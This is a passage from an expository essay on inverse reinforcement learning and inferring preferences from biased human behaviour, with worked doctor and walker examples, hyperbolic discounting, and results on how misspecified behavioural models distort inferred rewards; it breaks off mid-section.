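Theorem 1, Lemma 6 and the sign reversal hold without further conditions. The two propositions require a "reasonable" programming language, in which the steps above add at most some small number of bits. A language could instead encode the true pair as the single symbol 0, which would make that pair the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and say that defining a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem. But using such a built-in encoding would only move the problem to the choice of language.

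Two explanations that are "about as simple" as each other can still differ in prior probability. If each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, a difference of 10 bits gives odds of about 1,000 to 1. The propositions don't determine whether the true pair or the reversed one would have that advantage.

Conjecture 9 is the least secure step. It holds that the pair people would consider reasonable is clearly more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for it but don't prove it. A full account of someone's biases contains a lot of detail, people disagree about what is rational, and nobody has found a simple procedure for separating preferences from errors.

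One reply is that the shortest program for a doctor's behaviour may work by computing what she wants and how she pursues it. The degenerate pairs would then have to contain that program too, and would be no simpler than the true pair. Another reply is that the same argument would count against preferring simple theories in physics, where doing so seems to work well. Physicists also split what they observe into laws and initial conditions, and could shift content from one to the other with little change in length. A defender of the argument can answer that physicists mainly need correct predictions, which all compatible pairs provide equally, while a hospital that wants to act on the doctor's preferences needs the right split. Even if both replies succeed, they don't rule out the sign reversal.

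Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational. People must share many of these, since they often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes. Such an assumption can be as modest as "she would rather her patients got the right treatment". But assumptions about preferences alone may not be enough. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that they would change few of its negative results about wrong behavioural models. Armstrong later proposed a research agenda in which people supply the assumptions and definitions, and an AI system does most of the inference. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) discusses this agenda.

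All of this concerns what a person does rather than how she decides. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker game in which Alice has a full house and will lose only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob to win and think, from his confidence, that he probably has the tens. Someone who could observe her reasoning could tell which, but only if they knew what each part of it represented, and nobody can yet read a human brain in that way.

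### Tasks with a known preference

An observer can break the sign-reversal tie by watching the doctor in a task where her preference is not in doubt. Suppose she takes a training exam that pays a fixed sum for each correct diagnosis, and the observer assumes she wants the money. One case has q = 0.9.

| What she wants on the ward | How she chooses | Her decision on the ward | Her answer in the exam |
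|---|---|---|---|
| The right treatment | Picks the best option | Treat | Heart attack |
| The wrong treatment | Picks the worst option | Treat | No heart attack |

If she answers "heart attack", only the first explanation fits, assuming she chooses the same way on the ward and in the exam. We must also assume that she wants the money, because a doctor who wanted to lose it and always picked the worst option would give the same answer. This is still a normative assumption, but few people would dispute it, and it replaces a doubtful one.

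An observer can also use the exam to measure an error. The doctor with c = 0.4 who halves the odds starts to treat at q ≈ 0.57 on the ward. The exam penalizes both mistakes equally, so an optimal doctor would switch to treating at q = 0.5. This doctor switches at q ≈ 0.67, where the true odds are 2 to 1 but she takes them to be even. An observer who knows that she multiplies the odds by some constant can infer that the constant is one half and correct her ward threshold from q ≈ 0.57 to c = 0.4.

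If the observer doesn't know the form of the distortion, they can vary the exam payments until she switches at the same q as on the ward. She switches at that point, q ≈ 0.57, when a false positive costs 0.4 and a false negative 0.6, so her c on the ward must also be 0.4. This works for any distortion that always rises with q, provided it is the same in the exam and on the ward.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a neural network could learn a person's errors in this way. The simulated people moved around a 14 × 14 grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One planned optimally and five had systematic biases: two overvalued immediate rewards, one looked only a few steps ahead, and two misjudged how reliably their moves would succeed. Each also had a noisy version, making 12 in all.

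Both algorithms assume that a person plans the same way on similar grids, and both train a network to imitate that planning.

- Algorithm 1 assumes that the observer knows the rewards on some grids. It trains the network on 7,000 of these, then keeps it fixed and searches for the rewards that best explain behaviour on 1,000 others.
- Algorithm 2 uses no known rewards and assumes that the person is close to optimal. The network first learns to imitate simulated optimal behaviour. The algorithm then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit 8,000 examples of the person's behaviour.

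The score is the true reward obtained by planning optimally for the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum. The table averages the published scores over the six people without noise and the six with noise.

| Method | Without noise | With noise | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimality | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann noise | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
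| Algorithm 1 | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Algorithm 2 | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Algorithm 2 without the optimal start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Exact planner that assumes optimality | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

Without the optimal start, Algorithm 2 recovers almost nothing, as one would expect when no assumption separates a reward from its reverse.

Shah and colleagues conclude that the gain from learning a bias is "dwarfed" by the loss from using an approximate network instead of an exact planner. They base this on the optimal person, for whom the exact planner scores 98.1% and Algorithm 1 scores 86.9%. The exact planner also scores higher on average for people without noise, but lower for people with noise. The grid is a forgiving test for the exact planner, which does well on biased people even though it ignores their biases, probably because most of them still reach the best square in the end.

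Later work suggests that the network limited performance, rather than the idea of calibrating on known rewards. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, train a network to infer reward directly from behaviour, without modelling the planner. On the same kind of grid, with about as many known rewards, they report scores close to the maximum for every type of simulated person.

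Another experiment used a simulated robot arm whose demonstrations circled the mirror image of the goal. This resembles the sign reversal, and 1,280 training tasks with known rewards were enough to resolve it. On a scale where 0 is the starting distance and 1 is the goal, robots trained on the inferred rewards averaged 0.93, compared with 0.96 for the true rewards. Standard imitation methods scored below zero. With only 80 tasks and 100 labelled states for each, the score for inferred rewards fell to 0.50.

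Schwarzer and colleagues' theoretical guarantee applies only if the behaviour in training and in use comes from the same distribution. For the hospital, this means doctors must make the same kinds of errors in the exam as on the ward, and equally often. Shah and colleagues consider their own version of this assumption strong, because people probably use different shortcuts for different tasks. If a network outputs only a reward, the observer also has no hypothesis class to check against other evidence.

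### Records of what the doctor saw

Suppose the hospital's computer logs every time someone opens an ECG. If the doctor never opened it before deciding, and had no other way of learning the result, her rule can't depend on it. The observer can then drop every class that uses the ECG. Opening an ECG is weaker evidence that her rule does depend on it, because she may open it and ignore it. The logs also don't record what a nurse tells her or how the patient looks.

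An observer can also change what the doctor attends to. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), people first demonstrate a task without guidance, then give more demonstrations after the robot directs their attention to features that the first set left unclear. The model assumes that their reward function stays the same but that how reliably they act on each feature differs between the two sets. The doctor could similarly judge some cases as usual and others with the ECG pointed out to her. If her decisions change, she had probably been neglecting the ECG. The observer must separately decide how much to trust each set, and the paper tuned those settings on simulated feedback.

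Even a complete record of what the decision maker saw doesn't determine what she concluded from it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives a medical example in which an AI system chooses between two treatments and correctly predicts the effects of both. Two causal models fit everything the system has observed. If a second drug then holds the patients' blood pressure at a fixed level, treatment 1 is better under one model (0.8 versus 0.2 on average) and treatment 0 is better under the other (0.8 versus 0.4). An observer can't tell which treatment the system will choose, even though its goal is known and it chooses optimally.

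### Laboratory measurements of biases

Experiments can establish the general form of an error, such as the Prelec function for distorted probabilities, but an observer also needs to know how large the error is for the particular doctor. Suppose a laboratory finds an average α of 0.65, with individuals between 0.5 and 0.8. The doctor in the earlier example starts to treat at q ≈ 0.027. An observer who assumes the average α would infer that this doctor considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as a needless treatment. The inferred ratio would be about 6 if α were 0.5 and about 15 if α were 0.8.

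Anchoring is the influence of irrelevant numbers on judgement. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that knowing it exists doesn't tell an observer how strong it is for a given person and product. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Interpreting this result as anchoring also requires the normative assumption that a social security number has no bearing on how much someone values chocolate.

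### The doctor's own account

The observer could ask the doctor which findings she uses. If she says she ignores the test but treats patients with the same symptoms differently depending on its result, her decisions are evidence against her account. Even if her decisions fit her account, they don't confirm it when another hypothesis class would produce the same decisions.

The doctor's view of her own errors is less reliable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people have blind spots about their biases and that the order of questions can change how they describe their values. In one study, people disagreed about the rational answer in the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which people often violate expected utility theory. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct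 their preferences rather than simply having them. If so, asking the doctor may partly create the preference the observer wants to learn.

### Theories of limited computation

A hypothesis class can also come from a theory of what the doctor has the time and capacity to do. Suppose there are six findings and she has time to read two. There are 15 possible pairs, so the observer has 15 classes to test against her decisions. If she can sometimes read three, there are 20 more. Someone still has to measure how many findings she can read.

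More ambitious theories try to explain biases as the best use of limited computation, perhaps in the environment where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann see this approach as a possible source of knowledge about planners, but consider it extremely difficult in practice. They also object that it wrongly treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

### When the observer knows only a bound

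If none of these sources yields a class, the observer may still know roughly how good the doctor is. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) takes limits on how far each of several people falls short of optimal and finds all the reward functions that fit. Combining people can narrow this set. For the nearly optimal doctor who treats from q = 0.40, the bound on her excess loss placed c between about 0.355 and 0.445. Suppose a colleague with the same c and the same mix of patients treats from q = 0.46 with an excess loss of at most 0.0008, which places c between 0.42 and 0.50. Together, the two bounds place c between 0.42 and 0.445, even though neither doctor need be optimal and the observer has no model of their errors.

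The hospital can then choose the rule that does best in the worst case over that range. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) develops this approach for reward learning in general. If the hospital uses the midpoint, q ≈ 0.43, as its treatment threshold, its loss per patient is at most about 0.0001 higher than under the best rule. The worst-case approach works only because the bounds have already excluded most preferences. If every reward function were still possible, even the policy with the best worst case could incur half of the maximum regret.

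## Sequences of actions: inverse reinforcement learning with a known bias

A doctor's decision about one patient does not affect who comes in next, so the observer can consider each decision separately. Many other choices are steps in a plan. Someone who walks past a shop may not want what it sells, or may be saving their appetite for dinner. To infer their preferences, the observer needs to know how they plan.

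IRL usually describes such problems as Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP has states, actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. A policy specifies what the person does in each state. As before, a planner turns a reward function into a policy. For sequences, a known planner replaces the known hypothesis class. The observer looks for rewards that would make this planner produce the observed behaviour.

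### The doctor's decisions as an MDP

In an appendix, Laidlaw and Russell write IDT in this form. The doctor can't see whether a patient is having a heart attack, so the problem is a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the person sees only clues to the state:

- The two states are "heart attack" and "no heart attack", and the two actions are "treat" and "do not treat".
- The reward is 0 for a correct decision, −c for a needless treatment and −(1 − c) for a missed heart attack.
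- The patient's findings are the clues, and their probabilities depend on the state.
- The next patient's state is random and does not depend on what she did, so γ makes no difference.

The doctor's decision depends only on q, her belief about the state. As before, if an optimal doctor treats, then c ≤ q, and if she does not treat, then c ≥ q.

A doctor who ignores the ECG also fits this description. She plans optimally in a POMDP that leaves the ECG out of the clues, and her belief is q_H.

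### Reward shaping

Sequences bring a new kind of ambiguity. Take any function φ that assigns a number to each state, and change the rewards to

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[φ(s′)] − φ(s),

where s′ is the next state. This change is called potential-based reward shaping, and it does not alter the best policy. Along any route, the φ added on entering a state cancels against the φ subtracted on leaving it. Only −φ of the starting state remains, and that is the same for every plan.

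For example, suppose a walker at a junction can go home, for a reward of 1, or turn into a street. From the street she can walk on to a café, for a reward of 4, or turn back, for a reward of 0. Let γ = 1 (no discounting), and let φ be 4 in the street and 0 elsewhere. With this φ, turning into the street earns 4, walking on to the café earns 0, and turning back earns −4. Every complete route has the same total as before, so we can't tell from her behaviour which set of rewards is hers.

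The difference matters when circumstances change. Suppose builders close the street, so that turning into it leaves her at the junction. With the original rewards she should go home. A robot with the shaped rewards would keep walking up to the barrier, because each attempt earns 4. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from sequences of choices. Rawat and Rust note that, in general, shaped rewards predict the same behaviour only as long as actions lead to the same states as before.

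The doctor's problem has a simple version of this ambiguity. Her decision does not affect the next state, so shaping only adds an amount that depends on whether the patient is having a heart attack. Those amounts are the baseline costs that we eliminated when we reduced the four costs to c.

Even an observer who knows the transitions, the discount factor and the form of the noise learns only the differences in value between the actions available in each state. With 10 states and 3 actions, there are 30 rewards but only 20 independent differences. Rawat and Rust describe two ways to address this. The first is to assume the reward for one action in every state. If this assumption is wrong, the model still fits the behaviour perfectly, but the inferred rewards are wrong, and predictions for new situations may be wrong too. The second is to observe the person in two environments where actions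 have sufficiently different effects, which determines the rewards up to a constant.

The cancellation also depends on how the person discounts. For someone who values a reward at delay d at 1/(1 + d) of its full amount, cancelling φ requires γ to be 1/2 at delay 1, 2/3 at delay 2, and 3/4 at delay 3. No single γ works, so this person's behaviour can in principle distinguish rewards that an optimal planner's behaviour cannot.

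### A walker who changes her mind

Discounting by 1/(1 + d) is called hyperbolic. Value falls steeply over the first few steps and slowly after that, so a person's ranking of two rewards can reverse as the rewards get closer.

Suppose a walker can buy a snack worth 1 at shop A, two steps away, or walk five steps in another direction to a restaurant where a meal is worth r. Shop B, three steps along the way to the restaurant, sells the same snack. The walker discounts hyperbolically and does not foresee that she will change her mind. She passes up A, sets off towards the restaurant, and then buys the snack at B.

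At the start, the snack is worth 1/3 to her at A and 1/4 at B, and the meal is worth r/6. Since the snack is worth more at A than at B, she must have taken the road for the meal. Hence r/6 > 1/3, or r > 2. When she reaches B, the snack is worth 1 and the meal, now two steps away, is worth r/3. She buys the snack, so r < 3. Although she never eats the meal, the observer learns that she values it at between two and three snacks.

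No exponential discounter who plans optimally would do this. With a γ below 1, passing up A for the meal requires rγ⁵ ≥ γ², and so rγ³ ≥ 1. Buying at B requires rγ² ≤ 1. These conditions contradict each other, because rγ³ is smaller than rγ². (Without any discounting, her choices would be optimal if r were at most 1. An observer who assumed this would conclude that she likes the snack at least as much as the meal.)

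If r is between 2 and 3, a hyperbolic discounter who foresees her own change of mind knows that she would give in at B, so she buys the snack at A, where it is closer.

| Value of the meal | Does not foresee the change | Foresees the change |
|---|---|---|
| r below 2 | Buys at A | Buys at A |
| r between 2 and 3 | Passes up A, buys at B | Buys at A |
| r above 3 | Eats the meal | Eats the meal |

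The observer also needs to know how steeply she discounts. If she values a reward at 1/(1 + kd), with k unknown, the same two choices imply

(1 + 5k)/(1 + 2k) < r < 1 + 2k.

If k = 1, r is between 2 and 3, and if k = 2, it is between 2.2 and 5. No r satisfies both inequalities unless k is above 1/4. An observer who doesn't know k can conclude only that r is above 1.5 and that a higher r requires steeper discounting.

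*Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (2022) simulates a machine that assists a person but is not given her k. When k was 2 or more, the simulated person took a time-inconsistent route. When k was 0.5 or less, she took the same route as an exponential discounter with γ = 0.95, so her route could not show whether her k was 0.5 or 0.1.

The paper computes hyperbolic values as a weighted average of exponential ones, so standard planning methods still apply. This identity holds only for a fixed plan, but the paper states it for the values of optimal plans. In the example with k = 1 and r = 2.5, averaging the best exponential values for the road gives 0.43, while the best plan on that road is worth only 2.5/6 ≈ 0.417 to the walker.

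### Inferring the bias together with the preference

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, assume that the observer knows which kinds of error are possible but not which ones a person makes or how strongly. In the terms used for single decisions, this is a list of candidate classes. Their simulated person chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × EU), as in the Boltzmann model. EU is the expected utility of an action considered at delay d:

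EU_d(s, a) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU_{d+1}(s′, a′)].

U is what she values, without any discounting, and a′ is the action she expects to take next. A *naive* person predicts a′ as if her later self would still discount from today's point of view, at delay d + 1. A *sophisticated* person predicts a′ at delay 0, the delay she will actually use when she chooses. The walker in the example is naive.

The person may also have false beliefs, such as thinking a closed restaurant is open. She starts with a probability for each possible state of the world and updates it by Bayes' rule as she sees more.

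The observer starts with a uniform prior over her utilities, beliefs, type (no discounting, naive or sophisticated), k and β, each within set bounds. For every combination on a grid of values, the algorithm computes the probability of her actions, then updates the prior. The result is a joint distribution, which can represent findings like "either she likes the café more, or she discounts less".

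Their map resembles the constructed walk. A vegetarian café lies beyond a donut shop, and another branch of the donut shop is slightly closer to the starting point. Alice starts along the shortest path to the café but turns into the donut shop on the way. If she had wanted donuts all along, the other branch would have been quicker. Under the model, either her choices are very noisy, or she is naive and values the café more than the donuts, but not by enough to resist them. Beth takes a longer route to the café that avoids the donut shop, as a sophisticated person would.

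Beth's route also leads towards a noodle shop that is closed, so it becomes ambiguous if the observer is unsure what she knows. She may be avoiding temptation, or she may prefer noodles and not know that the shop is closed.

The model can also infer a preference that goes against the majority of choices. In one set of three walks, a person ends up with donuts twice and at the café once. The model gives a probability of 0.59 (95% interval ±0.05) that she prefers the café, and this rises if the prior makes very noisy choices less likely. A model without time inconsistency infers that she prefers donuts and has to treat one of the walks as noise. The evidence for the café is weak, but the two models would lead to different restaurant recommendations.

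Evans and colleagues then asked people to interpret the same walks. In the first experiment, 120 participants saw two earlier walks that suggested a preference for the café, followed by either Alice's or Beth's route. They rated several explanations on a scale from 1 to 3. They rated "giving in to temptation" highest for Alice and "avoiding temptation" highest for Beth, above explanations such as wanting variety or a long walk. When participants saw no earlier walks and the walker might have been misinformed, they produced a range of explanations, as the model does.

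These results are evidence that the model's inferences from behaviour resemble people's. They don't show that the inferences are correct, because Alice and Beth are fictional and have no preferences to check against. The method also assumes that undiscounted utility represents what a person really wants. Someone who considers wanting the donut at the door an equally genuine preference would describe Alice differently, and her route doesn't show which description is right.

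### When a bias makes behaviour more informative

In the constructed example, the naive walker's behaviour reveals more about r than an optimal walker's does. Suppose r is uniformly distributed between 0 and 4. The naive walker then buys at A with probability 1/2, buys at B with probability 1/4 and eats the meal with probability 1/4, so her behaviour carries 1.5 bits of information about r. An exponential discounter who plans optimally only buys at A or eats the meal, so her behaviour can carry at most 1 bit. The sophisticated walker's behaviour carries about 0.8 bits.

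The simulations by Chan and colleagues, which found the same pattern for most of the biases they studied, start from the Bellman equation. This states that the value of a state is the reward for the best action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. Each bias changes one part of the calculation:

| Bias | What changes |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann noise | An average weighted towards better actions replaces the best action |
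| Illusion of control | Each transition probability is raised to a power n, then rescaled |
| Optimism or pessimism | Good outcomes (ω above 0) or bad ones (ω below 0) seem more likely |
| Distorted gains and losses | Rewards count on a logarithmic scale, with a separate weight for losses |
| Attention to peaks | The highest reward along the way counts, not the sum |
| Short-sighted discounting | γ is lower |
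| Limited planning depth | Rewards more than a fixed number of steps away count for nothing |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Value falls steeply at first and slowly later |

Each random environment had 10 states and two actions. Three of the states carried rewards, each at one of four levels, which gives 64 possible reward functions. The observer knew the bias and its strength, watched 3, 15 or 30 steps, and updated by Bayes' rule. The measure is log loss, the average of −log P, where P is the observer's final probability for the true reward function. Log loss is log 64 ≈ 4.16 if the observer considers all 64 equally likely, and 0 if it is certain of the true one. When the observer's model is correct, a lower log loss means exactly that the behaviour carried more information about the reward function.

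After 30 steps, strong optimism (ω = 3.16) gave the best inference, followed by illusion of control with n = 0.1 and Boltzmann noise with β = 10. The advantage over rational behaviour grew with the number of steps. A small grid world gave similar results.

A power of n = 0.1 makes all possible outcomes of an action seem almost equally likely. This is close to the opposite of an illusion of control, which corresponds to a high n. The comparison also uses the most informative strength of each bias, which a real person's bias may not have. At many other strengths, especially extreme ones, the observer learned less than from a rational person. Chan and colleagues report p < 0.001 for every bias that improved on rational behaviour. But they could simulate as much data as they liked, and with more than 800,000 degrees of freedom even a tiny difference would be significant.

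The experiments use simulations because an experimenter can't assign biases to real people or observe their true rewards. Inferring those rewards from behaviour requires assuming a model of the errors, so the inferred rewards can't then be used to test that model.

### How far ahead the person looks

Limited planning depth is a simple model of a computation budget. The observer knows how the person searches for a plan but not how many steps ahead she looks, and tries to infer that number along with her preferences.

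If the walker looks only one step ahead, her two choices carry no information about r. At the start she sees neither the shop nor the restaurant, so she may take the road by chance. At B she sees the snack but not the meal, and buys the snack no matter how good the meal would have been.

It can be hard to tell a small budget from steep discounting, because both lead a person to turn down distant rewards. The observer can separate them by making the distant reward larger. Suppose B is closed and the restaurant can be at any distance D. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 prefers a meal worth r to the snack at A as long as r/(1 + D) is above 1/3. She will walk up to 6 steps for the meal if r = 2.5, and up to 13 if r = 5. A person who looks 6 steps ahead and doesn't discount will walk up to 6 steps in both cases, because she doesn't consider anything farther away. The observer can infer her budget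 from this limit, but can learn only that she values each meal more than a snack, not by how much.

### Demonstrators with a bound on their errors

An observer with no model of the bias can still use the method of *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, which needs only a bound on each demonstrator's loss.

The conclusion about the walker is weaker than before. She ended up with a snack worth 1. If the meal's value r was higher, she lost r − 1, ignoring delay. An observer who knows that she lost at most 1.5 can conclude that r is at most 2.5. The observer learns nothing further from her passing up A, since she got a snack either way.

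The paper also shows when an extra demonstrator is certain to narrow the set of possible rewards. It describes each demonstrator by how often they take each action in each state, giving later steps less weight, and scales the rewards to sum to 1 over all state-action pairs. If the earlier demonstrators used z different pairs in total, and a new one spends a share α of their time on other pairs, the set is certain to shrink when the bound on the new demonstrator's loss is below α/z.

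A reward function that gives 1/z to each of the z pairs and nothing to any other shows why. All the earlier demonstrators were optimal under this function, so they can't rule it out. The newcomer loses α/z under it, which is more than the newcomer's bound allows, so adding the newcomer rules it out. With 20 pairs and α = 0.3, the bound on the newcomer's loss has to be below 0.015.

The paper gives two guarantees on how much the truly optimal policy could lose under any of the rewards that remain. The loss is small if some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to the optimal policy and the demonstrators' bounds are tight. It can also be small if nobody comes close, provided every badly wrong reward function is excluded by some demonstrator's bound. In the worst cases the paper constructs, a standard method based on Boltzmann noise and one based on ranking the demonstrators keep a fixed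 error even as the first guarantee becomes arbitrarily tight.

The guarantees assume that the bounds are correct, because a bound that is too strict can exclude the true reward function. A reward function that gives the same amount to every action always remains possible, since every policy is optimal under it, so the observer needs another criterion to pick a useful reward function from the set.

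### Beliefs and preferences together

Suppose the walker reads a notice at B that the restaurant is closed. Buying the snack is then no sign of temptation, and the observer can conclude only that r is above 2, based on the start of her walk. Even this requires knowing what she believed when she set out.

Rawat and Rust conclude that behaviour alone cannot determine a person's rewards, discount factor and beliefs about the effects of their actions, even if the person is rational apart from random shocks. Economists often take the discount factor as given and assume that beliefs are accurate, so they can estimate the beliefs from what actually happens. The observer can instead assume the rewards and infer the beliefs. One study did this for professional tennis players, who presumably want to win, and estimated how they thought the direction of a serve affects their chances.

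The random part of behaviour is ambiguous too. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that two common models of it make identical predictions. In the model that economists use, the person always picks the best option, but each option's value includes a random shock that only they can see. In maximum-entropy IRL, the person has no such information and gets extra reward for choosing unpredictably. When their scales match, both models give the same Boltzmann choice probabilities in every state. So if the walker buys a snack on one day in ten, she may have been hungrier on those days or chosen at random, and no number of recorded walks would show which. An assistant that steered her past the shop would be wrong if she had been hungrier.

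The table lists what an observer would conclude from the walker's original two choices under different assumptions about her.

| Assumption about the walker | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Naive, k = 1 | r is between 2 and 3 |
| Naive, k unknown | r is above 1.5 and k above 1/4 |
| Naive, k = 1, learns at B that the restaurant is closed | r is above 2 |
| Sophisticated, k = 1 | No value of r fits without random slips |
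| Optimal, exponential discounting with γ below 1 | No value of r fits without random slips |
| Optimal, no discounting | r is at most 1 |
| Looks one step ahead | None |
| Any errors, with a total loss of at most 1.5 | r is at most 2.5 |

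## What a wrong model does, and how to detect it

If we assume the wrong planner for a walker, or the wrong hypothesis class for a doctor, the harm depends on how far the inferred preference can be from the true one and on whether we can tell from the person's decisions that the model is wrong.

### When an inference survives a wrong model

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a framework for this problem, and Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, extended it to measure the size of the error. The person follows one behavioural model, g, while the observer assumes another, f, and looks for a reward function that would produce the observed behaviour under f. The 2024 paper calls f *ε-robust to misspecification with g* if four conditions hold:

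1. Every reward function that explains the person's behaviour under f is within ε of the true one.
2. The same would be true if f were the correct model.
3. Under f, some reward function explains any behaviour that g can produce.
4. f and g are different.

The doctor who halves the odds of a heart attack is a simple case. An observer who assumes she is optimal infers 2c/(1 + c) instead of c, which is too high by c(1 − c)/(1 + c). This error is at most about 0.172, at c ≈ 0.41. So if we measure distance by the difference in c, the optimal model is 0.172-robust to halved odds.

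The doctor who ignores the ECG fails condition 3, because no value of c would make an optimal doctor decide as she does. A complete record of decisions is therefore enough to detect errors that fail condition 3, but not errors that meet it.

For sequences of actions, Skalse and Abate measure the distance between reward functions with STARC, which removes shaping and differences of scale before comparing them. The distance is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated.

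The 2023 paper covers only whether the inferred reward function is equivalent to the true one, not how far apart they are. If equivalent means having the same optimal policies, the Boltzmann model works for any person who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. If it means ranking all policies in the same order, the model tolerates only a wrong β. The optimality model tolerates no error under either standard.

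None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate's 2024 paper shows that even nearly correct values don't guarantee a similar ranking of policies, contrary to what they presumed in 2023.

### A slightly wrong discount factor

Theorem 4 of the 2024 paper applies to any behavioural model whose predictions don't change under reward shaping with the model's own discount factor. The optimal, Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models all have this property. Suppose the person discounts with γ₂ and the observer assumes a different γ₁, however close to γ₂. If at least one choice affects which state comes next, the observer's model is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5.

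For example, a walker at a junction can go straight home or take a street with a bakery. Her true γ is 0.99, but the observer assumes 0.98.

| | Her rewards | Rewards the observer might infer |
|---|---|---|
| Going straight home | 1 | 1 |
| Entering the street | 4 | 396 |
| Walking home from the street | 0 | −400 |
| Value of the bakery route at γ = 0.98 | 4 | 4 |
| Value of the bakery route at γ = 0.99 | 4 | 0 |

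At γ = 0.98, each route has the same value under both sets of rewards, so the observer's model fits her behaviour equally well with either set. But a robot that planned for her with the second set and her real γ would take her straight home, even though she prefers the bakery. At γ = 0.99, the two sets rank her routes in opposite orders, so the STARC distance between them is 1.

The example also shows that the theorem relies on allowing very large rewards. The observer has to explain a preference worth 3 with rewards of several hundred that almost cancel. If γ₁ and γ₂ were only 0.001 apart, the rewards would have to be in the thousands. An observer who knew that the decision maker's rewards were all between −100 and 100 could not make this mistake. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards may avoid their negative results, but the restricted set must still contain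 the true reward function.

Theorem 5 is the corresponding result for transition probabilities. The example is a grid where the ground may be slippery. On slippery ground, a person who steps right moves one square straight right, diagonally up-right or diagonally down-right, each with probability one third. Suppose one person gets a reward of 1 for each move, while another gets −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal one. Both average 1, so both keep stepping right (we can choose the rewards for the other directions in the same way). On dry ground, stepping right always produces the straight move, so the second person would avoid stepping right. An observer who wrongly believes the ground is dry would think they both like going right.

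No continuous model, including the Boltzmann model, guarantees a small STARC distance when behaviour differs slightly, for whatever reason, from what the model predicts. Consider a person with β = 1 whose two options differ in value by 0.02. She picks the better one 50.5% of the time. If her preference were reversed, she would pick it 49.5% of the time, so a change of one percentage point reverses the inferred preference. This error may matter little, because a person so close to indifferent would lose little by getting the other option. The STARC distance does not reflect this, since it compares rankings and not how strongly the person cares.

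### Errors that stay in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They describe the reward function by parameters θ, such as the value of reaching a goal, and measure the reward error by the squared distance between the inferred and true θ. They measure the error in the behavioural model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the predicted and actual action probabilities, which is 0 when the two agree.

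"On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models" shows that when actions are continuous, then for any model, any dataset and any limit on the KL divergence between the model and the person's choices, there is a worst-case person who stays within the limit in every state but whose inferred θ is badly wrong. For example, suppose a person makes a single choice of a number a between 0 and 1, with reward a^θ(1 − a)^(1−θ), so she prefers low numbers if θ is near 0 and high numbers if it is near 1. She follows the Boltzmann model, except that if θ is below 0.001, she is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose from a tiny interval around one particular number. If that number is 1 and her θ is in fact close to 0, an observer who sees her choose it once will infer that θ is close to 1.

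Narrowing the interval can make the KL divergence arbitrarily small. At a width of 10⁻¹², the divergence is about 0.006, but the person chooses from the interval only about 3 times in 10,000. The observed choice still counts as likely under the theorem because no other number has a higher probability density. But an observer who saw a thousand of her choices would correct the estimate. Hong and colleagues also consider such a case unlikely in practice.

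Their positive result requires *strong log-concavity*. For every action, the logarithm of its probability must curve downwards as θ changes, by at least some constant κ. Then the expected squared error in θ is at most

(2/κ) × the average KL divergence,

where the average is over the states the person visits, at the true θ.

With unlimited data, the observer picks the θ that fits best. If the true θ is at distance d from that one, log-concavity means that it fits worse by at least κd²/2. The true θ fits worse than a perfect model only by the KL divergence, so κd²/2 cannot be larger than the KL divergence. This argument needs log-concavity only for the observer's own model, where the observer can check it, although Hong and colleagues also assume it for the person's actual behaviour.

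The constant 2/κ can make the bound useless. For a Boltzmann doctor with β = 10, the curvature in c is β² × P(treat) × (1 − P(treat)), which falls to about 0.0045 in the most clear-cut cases, so 2/κ is about 440. At a KL divergence of just 0.0023, the bound allows a squared error of 1, which is larger than any possible squared error in c.

The condition can also fail in ordinary problems. Hong and colleagues give a 3 × 3 grid where going up is optimal when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. The probability of going up therefore has two peaks as θ varies.

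Their experiments test whether the error stays in proportion for more natural biases:

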